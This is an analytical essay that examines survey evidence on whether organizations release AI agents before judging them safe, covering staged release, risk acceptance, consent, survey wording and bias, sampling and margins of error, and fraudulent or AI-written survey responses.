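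VentureBeat's surveys support the premise that some faults appear only in use. In August, 61% of respondents whose organizations test before deployment said that, in the past year, an agent or another feature built on a language model had passed internal tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. In June, the most common reason respondents gave for distrusting automated evaluation was poor agreement between tests and real-world outcomes. The failures reported in August included wrong answers and broken workflows, so many were probably not dangerous. Some may also reflect poor tests, and a company can't claim that release was the only way to find a fault if more thorough testing could have found it.

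A limited release can expose rare faults that testing misses. Suppose the bank's customer-service agent reveals another customer's data once in every 50,000 conversations. The bank's 10,000 test conversations would have only about an 18% chance of exposing this fault (1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^10,000), so the agent would probably pass.

If the bank then opens the agent to all its customers, who hold 2 million conversations a month, it should expect 40 leaks in the first month. If it starts with 5% of them, it should expect two leaks, with an 86% chance of at least one. The bank would probably still encounter the fault, but with a twentieth of the harm.

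This works only if the bank notices the leaks. If staff recognize just one leak in ten, the chance that they discover the fault during the month of limited release drops to 18%, no better than in testing. The bank would probably conclude that the agent was safe and extend it to everyone.

### Accepting a risk that remains

Information security has a longer tradition of releasing systems with known weaknesses. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), which is separate from its AI framework, describes how US federal agencies do it. Before a system goes into operation, a senior manager called the authorizing official receives a file containing the security assessment and a plan, with dates, for correcting the remaining weaknesses. The official then grants or denies an authorization to operate. In granting it, the official explicitly accepts the remaining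 risk and cannot delegate that acceptance. The authorization can carry conditions and an expiry date.

The framework assumes that every useful system has some weaknesses. If a security team could block a release whenever it had a concern, it would block nearly everything, and the agency would keep using older systems with their own weaknesses. Security staff therefore find and describe the problems, and a manager who also answers for the agency's services decides whether the benefit is worth the risk.

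A security officer in TrendAI's sample whose "extreme" concern was overridden may be describing a reckless launch, or a process that worked as intended, in which she raised the concern and the responsible executive read it, restricted the system and accepted the remaining risk in writing. The second case is a risk acceptance, and it is not early deployment if the executive had the final say. A preference for speed is not proof of recklessness either, even though Quinn's *Are Tech Leaders Prioritising AI Speed Over Safety?* reports that 85% of technology executives in an EY poll put speed to market above exhaustive vetting.

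### Conditions for a sound early release

Both arguments are sound only under certain conditions. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society and lists 16 conditions for conducting it responsibly. They include having no other reasonable way to learn about the risks, containing those risks, monitoring, scaling up gradually, being able and willing to stop, and making clear who is responsible. Four of these matters can be compared with what organizations report: exposure, monitoring, reversibility and responsibility.

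Exposure depends on what a system is allowed to do as well as on how many people use it. An agent that can give 1,000 customers one refund each of up to $50 can waste at most $50,000, but one that approves business loans could lose more than that in a single decision. In an EY and Oxford Economics survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders, 41% said that agents could make or approve material business decisions (EconoTimes, *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*, 2026). That seems to go beyond a small trial, although a person may still have done a final check on some of those decisions.

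Monitoring has to catch the faults that matter, but in VentureBeat's June survey, 51% of organizations monitored only whether an agent was functioning, such as whether it responded and how fast, while 23% ran automatic checks on whether its answers were right. If the bank's agent leaked an account number in a prompt reply, the first kind of monitoring would record a successful conversation. In the survey by EY and Oxford Economics, only 6% of leaders said their organizations had monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents. At least 35% therefore let agents make or approve material decisions without such coverage. The 6% doesn't measure how many individual releases were monitored well, because an organization can watch one new agent closely while neglecting its older ones.

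Careful monitoring need not burden the business. According to EY's release on that survey (2026), organizations with these controls were more likely to report greater savings. The controls did not necessarily produce the savings, since well-run companies may be better at both monitoring and saving money.

A staged release is of little use if the organization can't withdraw the system. Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026) reports that most organizations would take at least several working days to suspend their use of AI after spending on it went over budget. They might act faster in an emergency, since a data leak is more urgent than a budget overrun. However, more than half of ISACA's respondents did not know how quickly their organizations could halt an AI system after a security incident, so it would be unwise to assume that most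 could halt one quickly.

Lastly, a particular person must have the authority to accept the risk and to stop the system. In the IBM survey, 61% of executives said decision rights for AI were clear and consistently applied. Quinn reports that only half of firms in the EY poll let their ethics and governance leaders halt unsafe AI projects. A company can give that power to someone else, such as the head of risk, but if nobody has it, nobody can withdraw the release when monitoring reveals a fault.

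These results don't show how many releases meet all four conditions, because the surveys asked different people, and asked about whole organizations rather than individual releases. But they make it doubtful that most early releases are careful experiments, since many organizations lack the means to notice a subtle fault and many can't be sure of stopping a system quickly.

### Consent

Even a careful release exposes people to a risk they did not choose. The bank found a fault when two customers' data leaked during its limited release, but nobody had asked those customers whether they accepted the risk. A patient in a drug trial is normally told the known risks and may refuse to take part. Van de Poel's conditions likewise require people in the experiment to know about it and be able to withdraw.

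Defenders can reply that customers meet unknown faults in every new product, and that a bank could never open a new branch if every customer had to agree to every small risk. This is fair when the fault is unknown and minor. It is much weaker when the company knows about a fault and keeps quiet, because customers could have phoned instead if they had known. It also fails for people who never use the system, because an agent with access to all the bank's accounts can reveal the details of a customer who has never opened the chat window.

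A company can meet part of this objection by starting with volunteers who know what the system gets wrong. It can also start with its own employees, although some of them may not feel free to refuse. The authorization process doesn't solve the problem by itself. NIST asks the official to consider risks to individuals and other organizations as well as to the agency, but the official still accepts those risks on their behalf.

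### Harms that withdrawal can't undo

Iterative deployment relies on the first failures being small enough to learn from. The bank can reclaim a mistaken refund, but it can't undo the disclosure of an account number to a stranger. A smaller release reduces the number of such harms but doesn't make them reversible. If a single failure could be catastrophic, even a release to a few users may be too large.

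OpenAI's release of GPT-2, an early language model, shows that a release can be gradual and still irreversible. The company was worried about misuse, so it published four versions of increasing size between February and November 2019 and looked for signs of abuse along the way. But each version was a file that anyone could download and copy, so although OpenAI could have stopped publishing larger versions, it could not recall those already released. If people can use a model only through the developer's own service, the developer can still restrict or remove it after release.

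Defenders of early release can accept that some harms are irreversible. They can limit a new agent to actions that someone can undo, and test the rest for longer. The bank, for example, could let the agent refund fees in the first month but not read other customers' accounts. The objection therefore rules out learning from release for some functions but leaves it reasonable for others, so an organization has to separately justify each permission it gives the agent.

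### Calling it an experiment afterwards

A company that rushed a launch to match a competitor can easily describe it later as iterative deployment, and its executives may come to believe that. If a survey asked executives whether their companies had released early on purpose, those at careful and careless companies could both answer "yes".

Documents from before the launch are harder to invent. A real plan for a limited release would state who will use the system, what staff will measure, and what result will end the release. At the bank, it might limit the agent to 5% of customers for a month, have staff read a random sample of conversations daily, and end the trial at the first confirmed leak. An outsider could then check whether the bank followed the plan. A record of stopping earlier releases would also help, since a company that has never stopped one may not be willing to.

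A signed risk acceptance is not conclusive evidence that anyone weighed the risk. An executive under pressure can sign one before release without reading the assessment, and the signature then protects the company more than its customers. But this defense requires a decision made before release, which limits the survey results it can explain. It could explain many of the overridden concerns in TrendAI's survey, because a company can override a concern after considering it and accepting the risk. It explains much less of EY's 47%, because a company that bypassed its own governance to meet a deadline may have skipped the process by which someone would have accepted the risk.

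## Whether survey questions capture a judgment that a system was unsafe

A manager who truthfully answers "yes" to a survey question confirms only what is in the question. To show that an organization knowingly deployed a system early, the question would have to be whether a particular system went into real use while someone responsible judged it unsafe. None of the best-known questions is worded that way. Some come fairly close, and press coverage has made others seem closer than they are.

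### Pressure to approve

In TrendAI's survey, 67% of respondents had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns, which doesn't mean that they approved it. TrendAI also doesn't specify a time period in its release, so the figure may include people who felt pressured only once, two years earlier.

TrendAI's *Securing the AI-Powered Enterprise* (2026), the web page for the full study, attributes the pressure to 67% of "global organizations", although the respondents were individual decision makers. If ten managers at a company approved AI and only one felt pressured, how the company is counted depends on which manager took the survey.

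The "one in seven" who called the concerns extreme but overridden are about 529 people if the share is of all respondents, or about 354 if it is only of those who felt pressured. TrendAI's Australian release supports the larger number, because it describes the equivalent Australian figure, 19%, as a share of "Australian respondents". The Singapore share, which techtouchasia's *TrendAI* (2026) gives as one in nine, is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean 22 of the 200 respondents there, or 15.

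Some of TrendAI's figures may also describe only part of the sample. In the American release, 64% of respondents had only moderate confidence in their understanding of AI law, but the figure is 55% in another version of the same announcement. The finding that 31% can't observe or audit their agents refers to business decision makers in the Australian release but to all respondents in the American one. TrendAI may therefore have mixed up results for business and IT respondents. If "one in seven" also came from only one of these groups, both 529 and 354 would be too high.

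Another weakness of the "extreme" result is double-barreling, which means asking about two or more things at once but accepting only one answer. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a paper on the use of surveys in AI research and governance, lists this among the wording mistakes that make questions harder to understand and bias the results. TrendAI's phrase combines an extreme concern, a decision to override it, and a motive (competitors and internal demand). A security chief whose extreme concern stopped a launch fits only part of the phrase, as does one whose board overrode a mild concern. If the whole phrase was a single answer option, some respondents may have chosen it because most of it was true. If TrendAI combined answers to separate questions, the phrase may not match what any one respondent reported.

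Journalists have resolved the ambiguity differently. Daily Tribune's *Firms rush AI rollout despite security risks* (2026) and TechRadar's report both describe the respondents themselves as going ahead. ITdaily's *Organizations ignore AI risks due to rapid deployment without governance* reverses the figure, reporting that only one in seven treated the concerns as decisive and that the rest brushed them aside. Even if "the rest" covers only people who had felt pressured, that would be about 2,100 people, four times the maximum that TrendAI's wording allows.

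### Prepared to support an agent

In Monte Carlo's survey, 64% of respondents said their organization had deployed agents faster than their teams "felt fully prepared to support". Unlike TrendAI's question, this one is clearly about deployment. But it is about readiness to support the agents rather than their safety, and "fully" sets a high standard. A respondent whose team can switch an agent off within a minute but has no written instructions for the night shift could truthfully answer "yes".

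Sekuj's title says that two-thirds of organizations ship agents before they are "ready to support them". It leaves out "felt" and "fully", so it presents a feeling of being less than fully prepared as the fact of not being ready.

Sekuj also reports that 63% of certain builders had discovered an agent accessing data or systems "they weren't aware of", but later in the same article calls this "unauthorized agent access". Some of this access could have been authorized, because a builder may not know about a permission that a colleague properly granted.

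Monte Carlo's *Agents in Production* (2026), the page that introduces the full report, concludes that the concept of "production-ready" needs further scrutiny. More than half of the builders did not report that their organization had documented, agreed criteria for readiness. They had to decide for themselves what "fully prepared" meant, so an anxious engineer and a relaxed one could describe the same launch differently.

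### Speed or exhaustive vetting

EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports that 85% of technology leaders put speed ahead of vetting. Atomik Research conducted the poll online for EY between January 30 and February 17, 2026. The 500 respondents held positions from director to president at organizations with at least 5,000 employees in the US technology industry.

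Respondents apparently had to choose between two descriptions of their organization. In one, it prioritizes speed to market and iterative innovation, and manages regulatory and ethical risks as the technology evolves in real use. In the other, it prioritizes "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment". Respondents chose speed over vetting by 85% to 15%. Since these add up to 100%, the question seems to have had no "neither" or "don't know" option.

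The words "exhaustive" and "total" make the vetting answer hard to choose. The invented bank's 10,000 test conversations are thorough, but they aren't exhaustive because they would probably miss a rare fault. An honest executive there might well choose the answer favoring speed.

A simple model shows how much the alternatives matter. Suppose companies are spread evenly along a scale from 0 (no vetting) to 10 (exhaustive vetting), and each leader picks the answer nearer to her company's position. If the speed answer is at 4 and the vetting answer is at 10, the midpoint is 7, so 70% choose speed. If the vetting answer is instead "we fix every serious fault before launch", at 7, the midpoint moves to 5.5 and only 55% choose speed, although no company has changed what it does. EY's margin of error of 4 percentage points doesn't cover this effect of wording, which is 15 points in the model.

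Each answer also combines two things. A company may vet a system thoroughly, testing it for months, but lack total regulatory alignment because it has not settled how a new state law applies to it. The speed answer includes managing risks, but EY omits this from its summary at the top of the release, writing only that leaders prioritize speed to market over exhaustive vetting. Quinn goes further, writing that the figures suggest firms are sacrificing basic safety principles.

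Another result from the same poll makes that inference doubtful. Half of the leaders said their AI governance or ethics leaders had full independent authority to halt even high-priority or revenue-generating projects that fail safety and ethical guardrails. Since 85% chose speed and 50% reported this authority, at least 35% must have given both answers. These companies may launch quickly, but their governance or ethics leaders can stop an unsafe project without asking the chief executive.

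Another 42% said that halting such a project required the board or chief executive to intervene or approve. That is a weaker check, especially when the chief executive wants the launch, but it is still a way to stop a project. In total, 92% described some procedure for halting a project. Asking whether anyone had ever used it would be more informative.

Nine months later, EY announced almost the reverse, that top executives put AI trust and data control ahead of deployment speed. The two surveys covered different people, and opinions may have changed in the meantime. The surveys also compared speed with different alternatives. Few executives would say they value speed above control of their own data, but many would prefer it to endless vetting.

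The March poll's other results have similar problems:

- EY defines autonomous AI as highly independent systems that can perform any intellectual task at or above human level across many domains. That sounds more like artificial general intelligence than an agent that refunds fees. When 97% called the pursuit of "broad autonomous AI" a high or essential priority, they may have meant either.
- Executives reported that 52% of department-level AI initiatives operated "without formal approval or oversight". An initiative that nobody formally approved but that a security team monitors could count or not, depending on how the executive read "or".
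- 45% reported a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the past 12 months. The leaks in question came from employees using unauthorized outside tools, so they are evidence about shadow AI rather than about systems the company chose to release. A suspicion that turned out to be false would also count.

### From doubt to failure

Sometimes the survey question is reasonable but later accounts distort the result. Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) covers 950 senior business leaders, surveyed between February 23 and March 18, and reports that 78% "lack strong confidence" that they could pass an outside audit of their AI governance. In its press release, Grant Thornton changed "strong" to "full". Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit* describes these leaders as unsure whether they could pass. The developer t49qnsx7qt-kpanks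 turned the doubt into inability in the title *78% of executives can't pass an AI governance audit*, and Intelligibberish wrote in its headline that 78% of companies "would fail".

The 78% appears to include everyone who did not choose "very confident", so a leader who was fairly confident would be part of it. Suppose the very confident 22% each have a 95% chance of passing, and the other 78% each have an 80% chance. The expected share of failures is then

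0.22 × 5% + 0.78 × 20% ≈ 17%.

On these assumptions, "78% would fail" overstates the number of failures more than fourfold. The real chances of failing could be much higher, but the survey didn't measure them because nobody audited the companies.

Grant Thornton's report similarly treats leaders' confidence in passing as the likelihood of passing. Among organizations with fully integrated AI, 74% of leaders were very confident of passing, compared with 7% among those still piloting. The report later describes the fully integrated organizations as "10 times more likely to pass", but the tenfold ratio compares only leaders' confidence, which may be misplaced.

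The report also notes that none of the 28 respondents in the earliest stage of AI exploration were very confident, and concludes that proof at that stage is "nonexistent". If 10% of leaders at that stage were very confident, a random sample of 28 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. A company that is only exploring AI may also have little to audit.

An audit result would not show whether a company had released an unsafe system. A bank could fail an audit because it keeps poor records of refunds that its AI agent makes correctly. It could also pass an audit of its committees and policies while the agent leaks data.

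### The habit of agreeing

People tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which survey researchers call acquiescence or agreement bias. *Some scientific knowledge is a dangerous thing* (2019) found evidence of this in the Eurobarometer, the European Union's series of public opinion surveys. On questions about attitudes to science, "agree" answers were typically more common than "disagree" answers, whether or not the statement favored science.

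*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of whether AI models share people's tendency to agree with survey statements, cites a 1999 estimate by Krosnick that the effect in people is around 10%. Respondents may agree because they treat the questionnaire as an authority and don't like to contradict it. Executives could be more or less prone to this than the general public.

Researchers can measure the bias by showing half of the respondents "We launched our latest AI system while a safety objection was still open" and the other half "We settled every safety objection before launching our latest AI system". Everyone who can answer should agree with exactly one of these statements, so if the two halves are comparable, the shares who agree should add up to about 100%. If 30% agree with the first and 85% with the second, the extra 15 points must come from people who would have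 agreed with either. The 30% would then be a poor estimate of how often companies launch over an open objection.

The surveys mostly publish results in one direction, such as the 78% in EY's March poll who said AI adoption was outpacing their organization's ability to manage the business risks. Some statements are also so mild that disagreement would be strange. According to Pogorelec's headline, 87% "say their AI controls need to work better". A careful security chief would probably agree, since improving those controls is her job. Suppose 85% of careful organizations and 95% of careless ones would agree. If the two kinds are equally common, learning that an organization agreed raises the probability that it is careless from 50% to only 53%.

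*Surveys Considered Harmful?* points out that choosing between near-synonyms such as "concern", "worry" and "fear" may also affect answers. TrendAI wrote about security "concerns", which is a broad word. Someone can be concerned about a system before anyone has examined it, and an examination can then remove the concern.

### Leaving out "don't know"

Many respondents don't know the answer, especially in large companies, and a survey that gives them no way to say so collects guesses. They may also pick the first answer that seems good enough, which *Surveys Considered Harmful?* calls satisficing.

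ISACA's poll shows how much a "don't know" option can matter. More than half of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system, but 82% of those who gave a time said within an hour. If the poll had left out "don't know" and the people who chose it had guessed in the same proportions, 82% of all respondents would have said within an hour, and the result would have looked reassuring.

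TrendAI's survey had a similar result on "kill switches", mechanisms for shutting down AI systems that fail or are misused. Around 40% of respondents supported introducing them, and nearly half were unsure. TechRadar instead reports that half were unsure how to implement one, which would imply they had already accepted the idea.

Extra options also leave researchers to decide how to count the answers. The Eurobarometer always offered "don't know" but offered "neither agree nor disagree" only in 1989, 1992 and 2005. The researchers who used its data therefore repeated their analysis with the neutral answers included, excluded, and merged with "don't know". *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) added a middle option or a "don't know" to existing poll questions to see whether language models would change their answers. A company that surveys executives could run the same test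 by adding the option for half of its sample.

A survey that asks whether a system was safe should offer "don't know" and "nobody checked" as separate answers. An executive who doesn't know may work at a company that tested the system thoroughly, but one who knows that nobody checked is reporting that her company deployed the system before judging it safe.

### Deploy, ready and safe

Counting pilots as deployment can more than double the share of organizations reported to have deployed AI. In May 2026, the software company Salesforce surveyed 2,025 people in 20 countries who influence their organizations' purchases of AI agents. It classed 30% as having deployed agents, 47% as piloting them and 23% as evaluating them. Including pilots would raise the deployment figure to 77%. *Measuring Agents in Production* also distinguishes production systems from pilots, but it calls both "deployed agents".

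Organizations often run a pilot to find out whether a system is safe, so a respondent who answers "yes, we deployed before we were ready" with a pilot in mind may be describing a reasonable test.

"Ready" can refer to the model, the controls, the staff or the customers, and "safe" can mean secure against attackers, unlikely to injure anyone, or lawful. TrendAI's release mixes these meanings. It begins with "known security and compliance risks" and then gives results about security concerns. A compliance officer might doubt that a chatbot's privacy notice is long enough, but few people would call the chatbot unsafe for that reason.

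Vague words also make it hard to compare surveys. In the survey by EY and Oxford Economics, 41% said that agents could make or approve material business decisions. In Grant Thornton's survey, only 5% allowed agents to execute high-stakes decisions without human review, while 60% limited them to automating tasks of moderate risk. Different samples may explain some of the gap. But a decision can be material without being high-stakes, and an agent can "make" a decision that a person reviews before it takes effect, so the same company could truthfully be among the 41% in the first survey and not among the 5% in the second.

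### What false answers do to the total

Even a well-worded question gets some wrong answers. Let p be the true share of organizations that overrode a safety objection, s the share of those that say so, and f the share of all the others that also say "yes". The survey will report

sp + f(1 − p).

Suppose that 10% of organizations overrode an objection and 90% of them say so. Suppose also that 20% of the other organizations answer "yes", perhaps because they count unprepared staff or a risk that someone properly accepted. The survey result is then 9% + 18% = 27%, nearly three times the true share, and two-thirds of the "yes" answers are wrong. False answers inflate the result this much because the organizations that did not override an objection outnumber those that did by nine to one.

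Rearranging the formula gives the true share for any reported share:

p = (reported share − f) / (s − f).

The table applies this to two results, as if each came from a direct question about the practice it describes. It assumes that 90% of the organizations that engage in the practice admit it and that "one in seven" is a share of all respondents.

| Share of the others who wrongly say "yes" | True share if the survey reports one in seven (TrendAI) | True share if the survey reports 47% (EY, governance bypassed) |
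|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 52% |
| 5% | 11% | 49% |
| 10% | 5% | 46% |
| 20% | Impossible | 39% |

If only one in ten of the respondents who should have said "no" wrongly says "yes", EY's figure hardly changes, but TrendAI's shrinks to a third of its size. This matters for the argument that organizations knowingly deploy too early, because TrendAI's "one in seven" is its most direct evidence of overrides. But "extreme" is a strong word, and people are less likely to agree by mistake with a strong, specific statement than with a vague one. The error rate also can't have been as high as 20%, because the survey would then have reported at least 20% "yes" answers.

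Surveys can also undercount these cases. People tend to give answers that make them look good, and an executive may not want to report that her company ignored a safety objection. If only 40% of the organizations that ignored an objection admit it, and 5% of the others wrongly say "yes", then the true share is about 27% when one in seven respondents says "yes". A researcher would have to check some of the answers against internal documents to narrow the range of estimates.

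### Questions about one release

Respondents could answer more accurately if researchers asked them about one particular system. The questions might begin, "Think of the AI system your organization most recently put into live use by customers or staff. Do not count pilots."

1. What is the system called, what does it do, and in which month did it go live?
2. Before it went live, did anyone assess whether it was safe enough to release? (Yes / No / Don't know)
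3. What did the last assessment before launch conclude? (Safe enough / Safe enough under certain conditions / Not safe enough / No conclusion / Don't know)
4. Before launch, did anyone responsible for safety, security or risk object to releasing it? (Yes, in writing / Yes, but not in writing / No / Don't know)
5. If so, what happened to the objection before launch? Choose all that apply. (Staff fixed the problem / Staff restricted the system / The person who objected withdrew the objection / Someone with the authority accepted the risk in writing / None of these / Don't know)
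6. How do you know? (I took part in the decision / I read the records / A colleague told me)

A "no" to question 2 means that the organization deployed the system without first judging whether it was safe. "Not safe enough" in question 3 means that it released a system it had judged unsafe, unless the answer to question 5 shows that staff dealt with the problem or someone accepted the risk before launch. "None of these" in question 5 means that the organization overrode its own judgment. An organization with untrained call-center staff would have no reason to choose any of these answers unless training was one of its safety criteria.

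Asking about the latest release also brings the percentage closer to the bypass rate per release. If 1% of releases involve a bypass, nearly half of companies could still report having had one at some point, but only about 1% would report one in their latest release. These questions would miss systems that an organization stopped before launch, so a researcher should also ask when the organization last canceled or postponed a launch for safety reasons.

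Some executives would refuse to name a system, particularly if they feared a lawsuit. The researcher could promise not to publish the names, or accept a description such as "customer-service agent, launched in March". That would make the answers harder to check, but the respondent would still be answering about one specific launch.

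## Whether respondents can speak for their organizations

Even when a question about one launch is well worded, the respondent has to know what happened and be willing to tell a stranger. The respondents' companies also have to resemble the companies the result is supposed to describe. One way to check this is to compare figures on AI use, which the US government, consultancies and software vendors all collect.

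### How surveys find companies

The U.S. Census Bureau selects the businesses that receive its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, which represent all US employers outside farming with receipts of at least $1,000. The bureau asks each business to respond once every 12 weeks for a year. The sample can include a bakery with three employees, and companies interested in AI can't volunteer for it.

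Many commissioned surveys start with people instead. A research firm looks for executives in an opt-in panel, or on a marketplace that sells access to many panels, and asks them about their job and employer to see who qualifies. Even for Pew's test of false answers, Mercer got the respondents from CloudResearch, which had got them from a marketplace run by Cint. In its note on the March poll of technology leaders, EY doesn't explain how Atomik Research found the respondents or checked their job titles.

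Random samples can also mislead, because most businesses don't reply. When the Census Bureau asked extra questions about AI in the winter of 2025–26, about 10% of the sampled businesses responded, or roughly 117,000. If 25% of respondents use AI, they make up only 2.5% of the whole sample, so the true share in the sample could in theory be anything from 2.5% to 92.5%, though neither extreme is believable. Unlike a firm that uses an opt-in panel, the bureau has a list of the businesses that didn't reply and can compare their size and industry with those that did.

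### From 25% to 89%

In the Census Bureau's latest results, 25.0% of US businesses used AI, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In McKinsey's 2026 survey, which Tinkoff and colleagues describe, the figure was 89%. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries, with central banks helping to get responses, and found that 69% of the firms used AI. It also notes that published estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cites an earlier comparison between Census Bureau and McKinsey estimates of about 9% and 72%.

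Part of the gap comes from how surveys define use. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", and measured use rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). A law firm that used AI only to draft advertisements could truthfully have answered "no" in October and "yes" in December.

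Naming examples in the question probably affects the answers too. The main European survey of firms lists eight AI technologies and asks about each. From the European results, economists at the St. Louis Fed estimated that about 34% of US firms used AI for some purpose, twice what the Census Bureau's broader question found. They suspect that one general question misses uses that a list would bring to mind. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) found that the bureau changed its wording again on October 19 and now asks about "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI. The 25.0% probably comes from this version, and the term may have puzzled some owners.

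Company size accounts for more of the gap. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ 56% of the workforce. About 2% of the firms that answer the Census Bureau are that large, compared with 27% in a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. Large firms also use AI more. By Willison's averages of the Census data up to early October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four.

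The same survey answers can give different results when companies are weighted by employment. Suppose 99 companies have ten employees each and one has 1,000. If 20 of the small companies and the large one use AI, then 21% of companies use it, but 60% of employees work at a company that does. In the Census data from the winter of 2025–26, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts AI use at 18% of firms, or 32% after weighting by employment. For the executives in the Atlanta Fed's survey, Allen gives 69% with every firm counted equally and 78% weighted by employment.

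Company size and weighting still don't explain the whole gap between 25% and 89%. If every participant in McKinsey's survey had worked at a US company with 250 or more employees, we would expect about 41% based on the Census data. Even among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the Census figure was only 50% to 60%. McKinsey weighted its participants, who came from 97 countries, by their country's share of world GDP, which doesn't correct for the kind of company they worked at. Of the 1,719 participants, 552 had also completed the survey the year before. People who repeatedly answer a consultancy's questions about AI probably work at companies that use it, though we can't confirm this from McKinsey's results.

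Payment records are a useful comparison because they involve no question to misread. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents an index from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. By September 2026, more than half of the businesses in the index were paying for AI. That figure is twice the Census Bureau's even though the index leaves out free tools, so Ramp's customers are apparently not typical businesses.

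These differences matter for claims about early deployment. Monte Carlo's headline about "two-thirds of orgs" comes from organizations with at least 1,000 employees, and fewer than 1% of US firms are that large. Their behavior still matters because they employ so many people. But most businesses are small firms, which the survey didn't cover, so the figure can't be applied to businesses in general.

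### Inviting only the buyers

Salesforce's *New Study of 2,025 Agentic AI Leaders* surveyed only people who influence purchases of AI agents. Its three groups (deployed, piloting and evaluating) therefore add up to 100%, with no group for companies that have no interest in agents. If only a quarter of all companies fell into one of those groups, the 30% that had deployed agents would be 7.5% of all companies.

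This sample suits Salesforce's main question, how quickly agents pay for themselves, but it is a poor one for finding out whether organizations hold back from deploying agents. A company that considered agents but rejected them as unsafe may no longer have anyone who influences purchases of them, and the survey would then miss it.

A survey of all businesses would include many that have never deployed an AI system and so can't have deployed one too early. To study whether organizations deploy too early, a researcher would need to screen a random sample of businesses and survey those that have deployed at least one system, including those that later withdrew it.

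### Margins of error in practice

EY reports a margin of error of 4 percentage points for its survey of 500 technology leaders. The formula for a simple random sample gives 4.4, so EY seems to have used that formula and rounded the result. The margin would be right if Atomik had picked the 500 at random from a list of all such leaders and all 500 had replied.

The margin-of-error formula doesn't account for a lopsided panel. Suppose half of companies use AI heavily and half lightly, and 70% of leaders at heavy users and 40% at light users think adoption is outpacing control. The true figure is 55%. A panel that draws 80% of its leaders from heavy users would produce a figure of 64%, which is too high by twice the quoted margin. Surveying 50,000 people from the same panel would shrink the margin to 0.4 points but leave the result at 64%.

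A random sample of 260, the size of Monte Carlo's, has a margin of error of about 6 points, but that margin applies only to results for the whole sample. The margin grows quickly as a group shrinks, and Sekuj reports many results for smaller groups, such as builders or senior leaders, without giving their sizes.

| People in the group | Margin if half say "yes" |
|---|---|
| 260 | 6 points |
| 130 | 9 points |
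| 65 | 12 points |
| 30 | 18 points |

The strength of one of Sekuj's comparisons depends on group size. Where engineering alone was responsible for an agent's failures, 63% of builders had discovered access they didn't know about, compared with 39% where engineering and leadership shared responsibility. If each group were a random sample of 40 people, the margin of error for the difference would be 21 points, and the 24-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance. With 30 people in each group, the margin would be 25 points, which is larger than the gap.

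The calculation also assumes that the 260 respondents work at 260 different organizations, which Sekuj doesn't state. Several people from one company are not several companies. If m people answer from each company, the sample is worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent answers, where n is the number of respondents and ρ measures how alike colleagues' answers are, from 0 (no more than strangers') to 1 (identical). If 65 companies supplied four people each and ρ were 0.5, the 260 answers would be worth 104, and the margin would be nearly 10 points. If colleagues always agreed, it would be 12. McKinsey also counts participants, so a company with ten people in its survey could weigh ten times as much as a company with one.

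### Impostors and AI-written answers

Mercer reports that dishonest members of opt-in panels disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, possibly because researchers look for those groups and the claim helps them qualify for surveys. Panel members have a similar incentive to claim to be executives when a survey is limited to executives.

The problem may be worse when a survey targets a rare group. Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud* reports that Pew consistently found 4% to 7% bogus respondents in opt-in polls. For example, a panel might send 10,000 members a survey for directors at companies with more than 5,000 employees, when only 100 of them are such directors. If 5% of the members are bogus and a fifth of those claim the job, 100 impostors join the 100 directors and make up half of the sample. Research firms can prevent some of this by checking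 work email addresses or professional profiles, so the share of impostors in any given survey could be far lower.

In one opt-in poll, 20% of respondents under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew repeated the question with a random sample by mail, 3% of young Americans agreed. Bogus respondents could inflate reports of overridden safety objections in the same way.

Stricter screening doesn't always make a survey more accurate. Mercer reports that in Pew's test, trap questions flagged far fewer suspicious respondents than automated screening or a check against voter records. But the voter-record check made the results less accurate, because the researchers removed genuine people. A survey firm that accepted only executives with an online professional profile could likewise exclude genuine executives who don't have one.

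Surveys of software engineers are closer to this subject. In *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) re-examined four of their own surveys, which had recruited people through the panel company Prolific and used attention checks and questions about programming. Two researchers checked the written answers for signs of AI, such as several people telling different stories in nearly the same form. They judged 9 of 128 professional developers (7%) suspicious, and between 20% and 31% of respondents in the three surveys about education.

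Removing the suspicious respondents changed most percentages by 3 to 6 points. Among the professionals, the share comfortable with using generated code without human oversight fell only from 24.2% to 23.5%. But nobody knows which answers AI wrote. The researchers had accepted as genuine nine of the professionals' answers that an automated detector rated as certainly AI-generated.

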